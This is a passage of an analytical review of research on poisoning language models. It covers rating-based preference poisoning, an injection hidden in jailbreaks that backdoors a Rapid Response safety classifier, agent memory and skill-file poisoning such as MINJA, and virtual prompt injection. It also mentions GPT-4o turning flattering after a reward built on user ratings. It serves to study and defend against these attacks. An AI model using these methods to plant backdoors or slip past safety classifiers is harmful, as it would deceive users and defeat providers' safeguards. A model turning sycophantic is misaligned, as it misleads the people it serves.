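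The multiple-choice scores also overstate what users would see. A model that must pick one of two sentences can choose the false one but not produce it when asked an open question. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions and had GPT-4o judge the replies, the attacks implanted invented facts and fake news only at very high volumes of poisoned data. The success rate was 16 per cent when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. The poster reports 11 per cent for invented entities and 8 per cent for fake financial news, compared with 65 and 86.7 per cent in the multiple-choice tests.

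When the attacker had direct access to the data, the model made the false claim in 93 per cent of open answers. This kind of training can therefore teach a false claim effectively, and the weakness probably lies in the coin toss. The model may learn to prefer the false sentence mainly when a prompt contains both sentences. If so, that preference does not carry over well when a user merely asks the question.

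The results for insecure code were more worrying. The attacker had the model choose between normal code for contacting a website and code that didn't check the site's identity, then upvoted the unsafe version. The open-ended attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Skipping the check takes one short setting in a common programming task, which may be easier to teach than a new fact. A programmer might also overlook it, since the code still runs. But the attack involved only one type of flaw, so it does not show that ratings can teach a model to write insecure code in general.

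Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. They say the vulnerability persists with both methods, but the DPO result is weak support for that claim. The attack's success rate under DPO was only 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on open ones, and the untrained model already preferred the poisoned answer about 5 per cent of the time on multiple-choice questions.

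The study simulated all its users, both attackers and honest raters. Its models had about 7 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. One person would also have had to supply a tenth or more of all the feedback. A cap like the one Bursztein recommends would make the attack harder. If a provider used at most ten ratings from each account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply the 200 poisoned examples in the main experiment. That would not stop a determined attacker, but the abstract's claim that "a single unprivileged user" can do this would no longer hold.

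### Attacks that the defender collects on purpose

A provider could decide to ignore ratings. It is harder for a safety team to ignore attacks, because it needs examples of new ones to train its defences. Many chatbots use a separate classifier to detect jailbreaks. In a scheme called Rapid Response, a developer retrains this classifier whenever somebody finds a jailbreak that it misses:

1. A person, or a model checking the chatbot's output, notices that a jailbreak got through.
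2. A second language model writes several variations of it.
3. The developer labels the variations as unsafe and trains the classifier on them, along with harmless prompts.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) says that Anthropic uses this framework in its safeguards and that OpenAI has proposed a similar scheme for agents. Attackers normally want to avoid detection, but here detection delivers their text to the training process.

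Huang and colleagues hid a prompt injection inside a jailbreak. The injection had no effect while the defender checked that the jailbreak worked. When a second model tried to write variations of the jailbreak, the injection made it write prompts of the attacker's choosing instead, and those prompts entered the classifier's training set with the label "unsafe". Prompt injection and data poisoning were thus two steps of one attack. The injection succeeded at inference time, against the model that wrote the training data, and the poisoning took effect when the classifier trained on that data.

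They tested this on LlamaGuard 4, an open classifier from Meta with 12 billion weights. The training set had 3,000 harmless prompts from real conversations and 3,000 variations that Google's Gemini models wrote from 900 known jailbreaks. Since each jailbreak produced about three variations, 18 poisoned jailbreaks were enough to supply 60 examples, or 1 per cent of the total. According to the paper's impact statement, one input can expand into hundreds of examples, but the attack worked in this experiment with about three per jailbreak.

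### Blocking harmless users

One aim was to make the classifier block harmless requests. When the planted prompts were harmless multiple-choice questions labelled as unsafe, the classifier learned to associate that format with unsafe requests. It then blocked 100 per cent of harmless multiple-choice questions, while a classifier trained without the planted prompts blocked almost none.

The attack could also target a particular subject or product. After an attack aimed at professional law, the classifier blocked 98 per cent of harmless questions on the subject. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked 77.8 per cent on average, compared with 4.7 per cent for other subjects. When the target was ChatGPT, it blocked 98 per cent of prompts that mentioned ChatGPT and 19 per cent of those that mentioned Claude. A provider would probably notice if its chatbot began refusing every question, but refusals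 on one subject could take longer to find.

This attack works in almost the same way as the 2008 attack on SpamBayes. In both cases, the attacker can add examples only to the bad category, and gives them features of good ones. The main difference is that SpamBayes trained on the attacker's own messages, whereas Rapid Response trains on variations written by a second model, so Huang and colleagues needed the injection to control what that model wrote.

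### Letting harmful requests through

Getting a classifier to accept harmful requests is harder, because the attacker cannot label anything as safe. Huang and colleagues did it with what they call an omission attack. They took harmless prompts that mentioned a certain concept, removed the concept, and got the edited prompts into the training set labeled as unsafe. The training set then contained similar prompts under both labels, but the concept appeared only in the safe ones, so the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of safety. An attacker could later add the concept to a harmful request to get it past the classifier.

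The poisoned classifier missed 96 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was a stock phrase about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It missed 98 per cent when the phrase named a tool that had not appeared in the poisoned data, which suggests that it had learned something broader than the exact phrase. It missed 87 per cent when the triggers were references to Harry Potter, while a cleanly trained classifier missed 6 per cent.

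Most backdoor attacks put the trigger in the poisoned examples, where a developer might notice it recurring. In this attack, the poisoned examples are the ones without the trigger, so a developer who searched the unsafe examples for a suspicious phrase would not find one.

The backdoor also worked without prompt injection, when the researchers put the altered prompts directly into the training data of LlamaGuard and a much smaller classifier. Protecting the model that writes the variations would therefore block this route, but the classifier would remain vulnerable to anyone who found another way to alter its training data.

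### The remedies Huang and colleagues tried

They first had a language model inspect each jailbreak before the second model could read it. The inspector missed 10.3 per cent of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned jailbreaks to get 18 through. For the hardest injection to spot, the inspector missed 24.1 per cent, so about 75 would be enough. The extra submissions make the attack meaningfully harder, especially if the provider bans accounts that submit jailbreaks.

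Cleaning the flagged jailbreaks worked less well. In 35 per cent of the correctly flagged cases the inspector deleted everything, and in 56 per cent it left traces of the injection. Discarding the whole prompt would be safer, but the developer would lose an example of a jailbreak that the classifier needs to learn.

The other remedy was to replace Gemini with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. SecAlign did not follow the injection, and the share of harmless law questions that the classifier blocked fell from 98 per cent to zero. The researchers tested this only on the attack on professional law. They warn that their injections were fixed and written by hand, and that other researchers have broken SecAlign with attacks that adapt to it.

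Huang and colleagues conclude that a rapid-response system cannot adapt quickly, generalise well and resist manipulation of its training data all at once. Their SecAlign result casts doubt on this as a strict limit, since changing one component stopped the attack without slowing the cycle. The limit may still hold in practice if adaptive injections keep defeating each new model. The researchers attacked their own reconstruction of the system, so their results do not show how well Anthropic's version would have resisted. Before publishing, they disclosed the findings to those they thought might be affected.

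### What providers train on

A provider's terms partly determine whether ordinary users can attempt any of this. In 2025, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out. If a user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI could use the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Anthropic began asking its consumer users in August 2025 whether it could train on their chats. Google said it used Gemini app conversations and feedback on them to improve its models, and that human reviewers read some of the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on business customers' data by default. Companies revise such terms often, so these details may have changed.

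The filtering that OpenAI and Anthropic described in those policies was mainly meant to protect privacy by removing or obscuring personal details. It would not remove a false statement about an imaginary animal. Providers may well have other, secret filters, as Hillel and colleagues acknowledge, and secrecy makes sense because attackers could study a published defence. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a provider limits each account's share of the ratings, or how long a rating waits before training. Cursor is unusual in having published that interval; its update cycle took about five hours.

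One incident shows that user ratings can change a commercial model's behaviour for everyone, including people who never rated anything. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users had rated answers they liked, and no attacker was involved.

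### No documented case in a language model

Nobody has publicly documented an outsider using prompts and ratings to plant a chosen behaviour in a deployed language model. The real-world attempts against Gmail targeted a spam filter. Tay was a deployed chatbot, but it is unclear how much it learned from its users. The attacks on Zephyr and LlamaGuard were researchers' own experiments.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. If a chatbot repeated a planted falsehood, users would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, and only the provider could trace it to a cluster of ratings. A provider that found such a cluster could delete it before training and would have little reason to announce it. Google's account of the Gmail attacks is valuable partly because companies rarely publish this kind of information.

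## Memories, retrieval stores and skills that persist without retraining

A planted comment or rating changes a model's weights only if a developer trains on it. But text can outlast a session without training, because many applications save it and put it back into the model's context later.

A retrieval store, such as a searchable collection of a company's manuals, usually supplies passages word for word. An agent's memory consists of notes about its users and past tasks, for example that a customer prefers aisle seats. The agent or a second model writes these notes. A skill file contains instructions for a type of task, such as reconciling invoices. People write many skill files by hand, but in a self-evolving system a model writes them from records of past work.

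Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as two operations. After session t, the system uses the record of that session, τₜ, to update the store M:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

At the start of a session, it searches the store for text that seems relevant to the user's request, xₜ:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The model then gives an answer y with probability p(y | xₜ + cₜ, w). The weights w never change, so planted text can affect a later session only if the search returns it. The attacker has to wait for the first session to end and for somebody to make a relevant request, but doesn't need a developer to train or release anything.

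### Where a planted item can fail

A planted item has to get through writing, storage, retrieval and action:

P(success) = P(written) × P(still stored) × P(retrieved) × P(acted on)

Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. At the writing step, a model often decides what is worth keeping and rewrites it, which may remove the attacker's point. During storage, later updates can merge, overwrite or delete the note. Retrieval is a competition. The software typically converts the request and every note into vectors, q and m, and ranks the notes by the cosine of the angle between them:

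similarity = q · m / (|q| |m|)

Only the few highest-ranked notes enter the context, so a planted note has to outrank legitimate ones. Even then, the model may ignore it or follow another note that contradicts it.

Improving an attack at one step can weaken it at another. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four published attacks on four open-source memory systems. Rewording the planted text to make it easier to retrieve reduced the share that survived being written to memory from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. The writing step also made retrieval harder. Attack text placed directly in the store was retrieved 93.1 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent after a memory system had rewritten it. A document collection normally keeps text as it arrived, so its retrieval rate is probably closer to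 the higher figure, and it lacks the accidental protection that rewriting gives an agent's memory.

### MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user

Earlier attacks on agent memory often assumed that the attacker could edit the memory store. In Dong, Xu and colleagues' *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, like any other user. The attack, called MINJA, works only if all users share one memory.

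Suppose the attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's data whenever somebody asks about patient A:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under B.
2. The agent reasons accordingly, and the system saves the question and the reasoning as a record.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter explanation. The agent retrieves the earlier records as examples and makes the same substitution.
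4. After several rounds, the explanation is gone. The last record pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B.
5. A member of staff asks about A, and the agent retrieves the record and copies its reasoning.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They used nine pairs of terms in each set-up, and for each pair they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 honest ones. On average, 98.2 per cent of the attack queries produced the false reasoning, and 76.8 per cent of the victims' later queries produced the error the attacker intended. The second figure ranged from 57.0 per cent on one medical database to 98.9 per cent for the GPT-4o shopping agent. Performance on unrelated queries hardly changed, except that accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 10 points.

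The medical and multiple-choice agents saved every record. The shopping agent saved only records of successful purchases, but the user decides what counts as success, and here the user was presumably the attacker. This resembles feedback poisoning, except that the attack adds a record to a database instead of changing the model's weights.

### Whether a fuller memory protects

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA's results came from "idealized conditions". They repeated the attack on a medical agent, first with an empty memory and then with six honest records, two of which concerned the victim patient. Adding the records cut the attack's success rate from 62 to about 6 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and from 53 per cent to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. Retrieving ten records for each question instead of three raised it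 again, to 38 and 27 per cent respectively.

The agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A planted record that mentions both patients is further from a question about A than a legitimate record that mentions only A, so the legitimate records tend to rank higher.

Dong and colleagues had also included honest queries, but none concerned the victim. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the memory already holds correct records on the same subject than about how full it is. When Dong's team tested larger memories by raising the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on one medical database but only from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent on another, and it barely changed for the shopping agent.

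The criticism rests on a small experiment with one pair of patients and two attack queries, where the original used 15. Sunil and colleagues expect that the millions of records in a real hospital would make the attack very difficult, but they did not test this. *MemPoison* (2026) gives reason to doubt it. Its single planted record ranked first in over 95 per cent of searches as the number of legitimate records grew from 1,000 to 7,000. That attack uses a trigger optimised to retrieve the planted record, and MINJA did worse in the same comparison. A large memory may therefore hinder attacks that rely on ordinary wording for retrieval, but offer little protection against those with an optimised trigger.

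### The same attack on five memory systems

Yang and colleagues studied how much memory design matters. They joined office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences, most of them 3 to 60 sessions long. The attacker's only action was to add text to one tool result, usually in the first session. The main agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with five open-source memory systems. In a second round, another model repeatedly rewrote the planted text for each system, using feedback from practice runs.

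In the table, "retrieved" is the share of later tasks in which the search returned at least part of the planted text, and "affected" is the share in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last column shows results from mixed tasks that followed about 50 sessions of honest conversation.

| Memory system | Stored, plain text | Retrieved, plain text | Affected, plain text | Affected, optimised text | Affected, after long honest history |
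|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Graphiti resisted best on the single-domain tasks, although it nearly always stored the text. Its search returns short statements about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those statements left out the planted instruction. Mem0 often dropped the instruction when extracting facts from each session.

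Letta was the most vulnerable to optimised text and the least vulnerable after a long history. It keeps a small core memory in the context across sessions, so an instruction stored there can affect many tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that older notes influenced what Letta promoted to this core. An attacker who reaches a user's memory early might therefore succeed far more often than the zero in the last column implies.

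An attack with a low success rate per task can also have a high success rate per user. After the long history, Memora's agent obeyed the attacker in 5.3 per cent of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.2 per cent of runs.

The optimised text also changed when the harm occurred. With plain text, the agent was more likely to obey in the session where it first read the text than in an average later one, but optimised text reversed this pattern in all five systems. Graphiti's agent obeyed immediately in 4.3 per cent of runs but in 9.3 per cent of later tasks, and Mem0's figures were 9.7 and 21.0 per cent. A developer who tests only whether an agent obeys a page while reading it would underestimate this attack.

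*Membrane* (2026) reports a memory that resisted poisoning better. It stores lessons about safe and unsafe requests for a guardrail model. When an attacker who controlled the feedback added poison at a rate of 20 per cent, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent, though wrongful refusals rose from 10.8 to 15.4 per cent. The search seldom returned the poisoned entries, a checking step removed over a third of those it did return, and the guardrail model treated the rest as information without authority. This last precaution is harder to apply to an assistant, because its users want it to act on what it remembers.

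### How a summary loses its source

Suppose one user tells her assistant that she lives in Seattle, while another user's assistant reads a third party's document claiming that the user lives in Seattle. Both assistants may save the note "The user lives in Seattle." Only the first user has given her assistant a reason to change an address, but the note doesn't show who made the claim.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations with the same claim and later task in each pair. In one version the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the action. They then had seven models summarise the conversations under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

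In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source justified. The remaining combination saved none of the unauthorised claims. The fault was less frequent than this count suggests. On average, the models overstated the authority of 17.8 per cent of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2 per cent with their limits intact and left out the other 74 per cent. But when the models kept such a claim, they overstated its authority about two-thirds of the time.

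Zhan and colleagues next gave agents notes with the source removed. The agents took the action in 50.3 per cent of cases where the user had not authorised it and 49.4 per cent where the user had. Because the notes were the same in both cases, the agents could not tell whether the user had authorised the action. Mentioning the source in the note's wording reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5 per cent. A separate label stating the source's authority reduced them to 5.8 per cent without reducing authorised actions.

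In a test that ran from conversation to action, a model identified the message each note came from, and software labelled the note by whether that message was from the user, the assistant or a tool. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while completed authorised tasks went from 139 to 140. The test used one model to write the notes and act on them, and its policy treated all tool output as unendorsed. A real deployment would need exceptions, such as for a company's own customer database, and an attacker might exploit them.

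The claim in such an attack can be true and need not contain an instruction, so a detector that looks for commands in web pages would miss it. The memory system itself would record an outsider's statement as if the user had said it.

### Backdoors in skill files

A skill file can also contain a backdoor. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) planted one by submitting tasks. In the systems they attacked, one model carries out the tasks, and a second model, the evolver, reads the records of their execution and revises the skill file.

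The attacker sends queries with examples of when an extra action is right and when it is wrong, and asks the agent to state the rule before applying it. The attacker repeats this pattern across different tasks and adds some ordinary tasks without the trigger. The evolver then writes the rule into the file because it resembles a procedure that works in many situations. The extra action in the experiments was harmless, such as adding a code to an answer or a spreadsheet cell. Luo and colleagues' example of a realistic equivalent is changing the payment account on an invoice.

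The experiments covered two systems, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, on three sets of tasks. A trial counted as a success only if the agent both performed the hidden action and completed the user's task.

| Model | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 70.6% |

These rates understate the backdoor's reliability, because the agents failed many tasks anyway. The GPT-5.5 agent on Trace2Skill completed 70.6 per cent of the triggered tasks, so it performed the hidden action in practically all of those. Writing the rule directly into the skill file gave a rate of 51.7 per cent with the Qwen model, hardly better than the attack through queries.

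Neither system consistently resisted the attack. The lowest attack success rate was 15 per cent, for GPT-5.4 with Trace2Skill on questions about office documents, but the agent completed only 20 per cent of those triggered tasks. On SkillOpt, the rule persisted through up to five further updates on honest tasks, and the rate stayed between 42.2 and 46.7 per cent.

Each update used only 40 records, so the five malicious ones that were enough for a 39.4 per cent success rate made up an eighth of the data. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors in weights depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, but nobody has shown that this also holds when a model summarises thousands of records into one file.

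### Real use and demonstrations

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the prompt contains instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Its researchers collected them over 60 days from AI-related links in email traffic, according to *Microsoft*, a Search Engine Journal article about the report.

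Businesses made these attempts on real users, but the count does not show how many succeeded. An assistant might summarise the page and save nothing, or save the note and never retrieve it. The sample also excludes links not sent by email, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is across the web.

There is less evidence of criminal use. To illustrate the risk, Yang and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on TrapDoor, an attack that spread through software packages to steal cryptocurrency. They do not explain what part memory played in it. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still introduced the attack as something researchers were warning about.

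Most of the other well-known cases are demonstrations. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) cites one in which malicious instructions persisted across sessions in Google's Gemini. Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* describes GhostWriter, an attack from New Mexico State University that planted false memories in about 98 per cent of attempts and activated them about 60 per cent of the time. Forcepoint has described a travel assistant that reads hidden text on a web page and recommends a fake booking service a month later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* says others have demonstrated this kind of attack on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These demonstrations show that products can be vulnerable, but not that anyone has used the method to steal from customers.

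### One user's memory and everybody's

If each user has a separate memory, one successful write affects one person. The companies in Microsoft's report tried to reach more people by showing many of them the same link, but each person had to click it. If 1,000 employees share a memory, one write can affect any of them whose question retrieves it.

MINJA requires a shared memory, because its attacker and victim are different users. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common, and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. But that setting controls whether OpenAI may train on a user's content, so it could let an attacker influence the model's weights but doesn't give users a shared memory. Their argument is stronger for the hospital agent, since doctors and nurses benefit from one another's past queries. Dong and colleagues also say that an attacker could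 reach a private memory by hijacking an account, but someone who controls the account can usually do more harm than adding a malicious record to its memory.

Private memory gives less protection against indirect injection, because the victim's own agent fetches the attacker's page and writes the note to memory. Private memory can also spread harm from one area of a person's affairs to another. When Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from different areas, text planted to cause harm in one area also caused harm in another in four of the five systems, though less often.

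The most dangerous arrangement for self-evolving skills, in which a system combines experience from many users, is still untested. Luo and colleagues list SkillClaw and FederatedSkill as systems of this kind, but their experiments covered only SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, which they describe as per-user systems. An attacker would need access to the victim's account in a per-user system, whereas an ordinary account might be enough to put a rule into every user's file in a shared one, although the attacker's records would be diluted by many more honest ones.

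### Poisoning or injection

One argument for calling these attacks injection is that the harm occurs when the model reads the attacker's text, or a paraphrase of it, in its context and acts on it. If the search doesn't return the text, the attack has no effect, and a fresh copy of the same model without the store behaves normally. The text also enters as injections do, through a query, a link or a web page.

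The argument for calling these attacks poisoning is that the attacker acts once and the harm comes later, possibly to someone else, and can recur for months. OWASP's list for agents reflects this by giving memory poisoning its own entry. The resemblance is closest when a system learns from experience. *MemForm* (2026) studies attackers who influence the experiences from which an agent forms its memories, including which experiences it keeps and the order in which it encounters them. In such attacks, as in those on skill files, the system infers the bad rule from examples, as a model does in training, so nobody has to write the rule into the store.

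A document planted in a retrieval store is therefore best described as a stored injection. A rule that an evolver derives from poisoned records is closer to data poisoning, even though the rule is just a few lines of English that anyone with access to the file can read.

Defenders can read planted text, which is its biggest practical difference from poisoned weights. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* (2026) notes that assistants' memory settings let people view saved entries and remove the ones they don't recognise. This works well for a note that praises an unfamiliar company, but less well for MINJA's final records, which contain ordinary questions and plausible reasoning. A model can't necessarily do this review for people either. When Sunil and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score new entries for trustworthiness, it gave full marks to all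 82 entries it accepted, 54 of which were poisoned.

Deletion is also difficult, because an agent that obeys a planted note may record what it did, and the new record can repeat the instruction. In the tests with optimised text, Yang and colleagues found that 37 to 63 per cent of the later tasks that retrieved the poison, depending on the memory system, retrieved at least one of these copies. Deleting only the original entry would have left the copies in place. A defender who knows when the attack began can restore a backup from before that date. This loses every legitimate note written since, but it takes far fewer resources than retraining a model.

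## Whether the same text acts alike in the context and in the weights

A planted note in an agent's memory affects an answer only when the software puts it into the context. If a developer later trained the model on the same note, it could affect every session or have almost no effect. If the two attacks have the same effect, the retrained model should answer much like the original model does with the note in its context.

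Whether the same text acts alike in the context and in the weights depends mainly on what the training examples contain. Take the instruction "Give all distances in kilometres." As with commands on web pages, training on that sentence alone mostly teaches a model to write it. Training on answers that use kilometres teaches the model to use them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) draws the same distinction between fine-tuning on a prompt, which pulls a model towards producing text like the prompt, and prompting, which makes the model continue from it.

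### Making an instruction permanent

The same paper introduced context distillation, a training method that copies the effect of a prompt into the weights. With the instruction about kilometres, it would work like this:

1. The developer adds the instruction to a question, such as how far Leeds is from London, and records the probability the model gives to each possible answer.
2. The developer removes the instruction and trains the model to give the same probabilities for the question alone.
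3. The developer repeats this with many other questions, so that the model learns the habit and not just one answer.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the objective as choosing the new weights w′ to minimise

KL( p(y | x + d, w) ‖ p(y | x, w′) )

averaged over questions x. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible answer, it multiplies the probability with the instruction by the logarithm of that probability divided by the one without, and then adds up the results. Suppose the model chooses kilometres over miles 90 per cent of the time with the instruction and 20 per cent without it. The divergence is then

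0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

Once training has raised the probability of answering in kilometres from 20 to 85 per cent, the divergence is about 0.01. If the developer then deletes the instruction, the model will still usually answer in kilometres.

*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) reports that the 2021 work distilled a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant always behaved as its developers wanted. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) measured how much of an instruction's effect remains after distillation. The model scored 9.0 on ten language tasks when it saw only the input, without instructions. It scored 43.4 with instructions in its context and 34.7 after distillation, so distilling the instructions into the weights kept about three-quarters of the improvement.

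Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, improved the method by training the model on its own answers. The model answers without the prompt, a copy with the prompt predicts each next token of that answer, and training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's. Prompts distilled this way worked better than the same prompts in the context. On medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4 per cent without a prompt, 72.2 per cent with one and 76.7 per cent after distillation. The distilled model had also practised on 6,400 answers to questions of the same type, so some of the gain probably came from practice and not from the prompt.

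Normally the developer chooses the prompt, which leaves an attacker no opening. But Ye and colleagues also distilled lessons that a model had written about its own past attempts at maths problems and games. They tried two versions, neither of which involved an attacker. In one, nobody checked the quality of the lessons before training, so an attacker who planted a false lesson in such a collection, as in the attacks on agent memory, could presumably get its effect copied into the weights. In the other, the researchers tested each collection on new problems and trained on the best one. That would tend to exclude lessons that hurt the model's performance, but it could miss a bad rule that applied only in rare cases.

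### Turning a document into an adapter

Ordinary context distillation needs a separate training run for each prompt. Charakorn and colleagues avoided this by training a second network that reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter for the main model in under a second. The main model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, the main model achieved 82.5 per cent of the score it got with the passage in its context. In a simpler test, it almost perfectly recalled a four-digit number hidden in texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although its context window holds only 8,000.

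If an assistant converted every email it received into an adapter, it would have almost no update interval. The question-answering tests, though, measured recall of facts, not obedience to hidden commands. The training objective gives some reason to expect that commands would carry over, because it trains the adapted model to copy whatever the original model does with the document in its context. A faithful adapter would therefore reproduce the original model's response to an injection, whether that model obeys or refuses.

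### Instructions that exist only in the weights

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) uses much the same idea for an attack. The work is early and the models it tested are now old, but it directly compares an instruction in the context with the same instruction trained into the weights.

1. The attacker chooses a topic and a hidden instruction, such as to be more negative about a politician whenever he comes up.
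2. ChatGPT writes several hundred questions about the topic.
3. A teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answers them with the hidden instruction added.
4. The attacker removes the instruction and gets the questions and slanted answers into the victim's training data.

The attacked model was Alpaca, which has 7 billion weights and was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, 520 of them poisoned. The table shows how often each model followed the hidden instruction.

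| Hidden instruction | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, instruction in context | Poisoned Alpaca, no instruction | Teacher, instruction in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be negative about Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| Be negative about OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Be negative about abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Insert a fixed line in Python code | 0.0% | 6.1% | 39.6% | 95.7% |

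The instruction had more effect in Alpaca's weights than in its context, partly because Alpaca followed instructions poorly but was trained on answers from a teacher model that followed them well. On the three opinion topics, poisoned Alpaca came within 5 points of its teacher. The effect claim therefore holds fairly well here if poisoned Alpaca is compared with the teacher's response to the instruction rather than Alpaca's own.

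A current model would probably follow the instruction in its context much more reliably, so the advantage of training it into the weights might shrink or disappear. When Yan and colleagues moved from a model with 7 billion weights to one with 13 billion, instructions to be negative became more effective in the context but not in the weights.

The line of code carried over less well from the context to the weights. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model struggled to learn it because the line had nothing to do with the user's request and appeared in a different place each time. It also needed more poisoned examples. Twenty-six were enough to make 26 per cent of answers about Biden negative, whereas the code instruction began to work only at about 260.

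Asking for unbiased answers in the prompt had almost no effect on the poisoned opinions. But text in the context can sometimes override poisoned weights. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which examples in the context defended against poison planted during instruction tuning. Examples may work better than a general request because they show the model what a correct answer looks like, but the two findings come from different attacks and do not test that explanation.

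### Training a model to obey injections

Poisoned data can also make a model more likely to obey injections that the attacker has not yet written. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on preference training in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*. For each poisoned example, they joined two unrelated prompts with the kind of phrase injections use to make a model abandon its task, and marked the answer to the second prompt as the better one. In the main experiments, they added 100 such examples to 1,000 clean ones.

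The models were tested on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. Each task served both as the user's request and as the injected one, giving 49 combinations. Under the strict measure, an injection succeeds fully only if the model does the injected task correctly and doesn't do the user's task.

| Model | Injection score after clean training | Injection score after poisoned training |
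|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.40 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o mini, which the researchers trained by supervised fine-tuning, went from 0.40 to 0.60. These models are all old now, and newer ones may resist better.

The change is smaller on a looser measure, which counts the injected task as completed even if the model also does the user's task. On that measure, Llama 3 rose only from 0.55 to 0.66. More than half of its gain on the strict measure therefore came from dropping the user's task, not from completing the injected task more often.

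The comparison with clean training provides a control that Boisvert and colleagues lacked, since their only baselines, 17 and 41 per cent, were from before fine-tuning. Models trained on the same clean data without the poison did not become as vulnerable, which strengthens the case that environment poisoning also makes agents more vulnerable.

The poisoned models also became more vulnerable to injections phrased differently from those in the training data, apparently because they had learned to give priority to a later instruction over an earlier one. An ordinary backdoor triggered by a single code word did not raise the injection score. Most of the poisoned models' scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed within 2 points of those of the clean models. On the preference-trained model, BEAT, a detector of backdoor triggers, caught nearly all injections that used the phrase from the poisoned data,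 but only 12 to 16 per cent of those that used no joining phrase. BEAT did worse after supervised fine-tuning.

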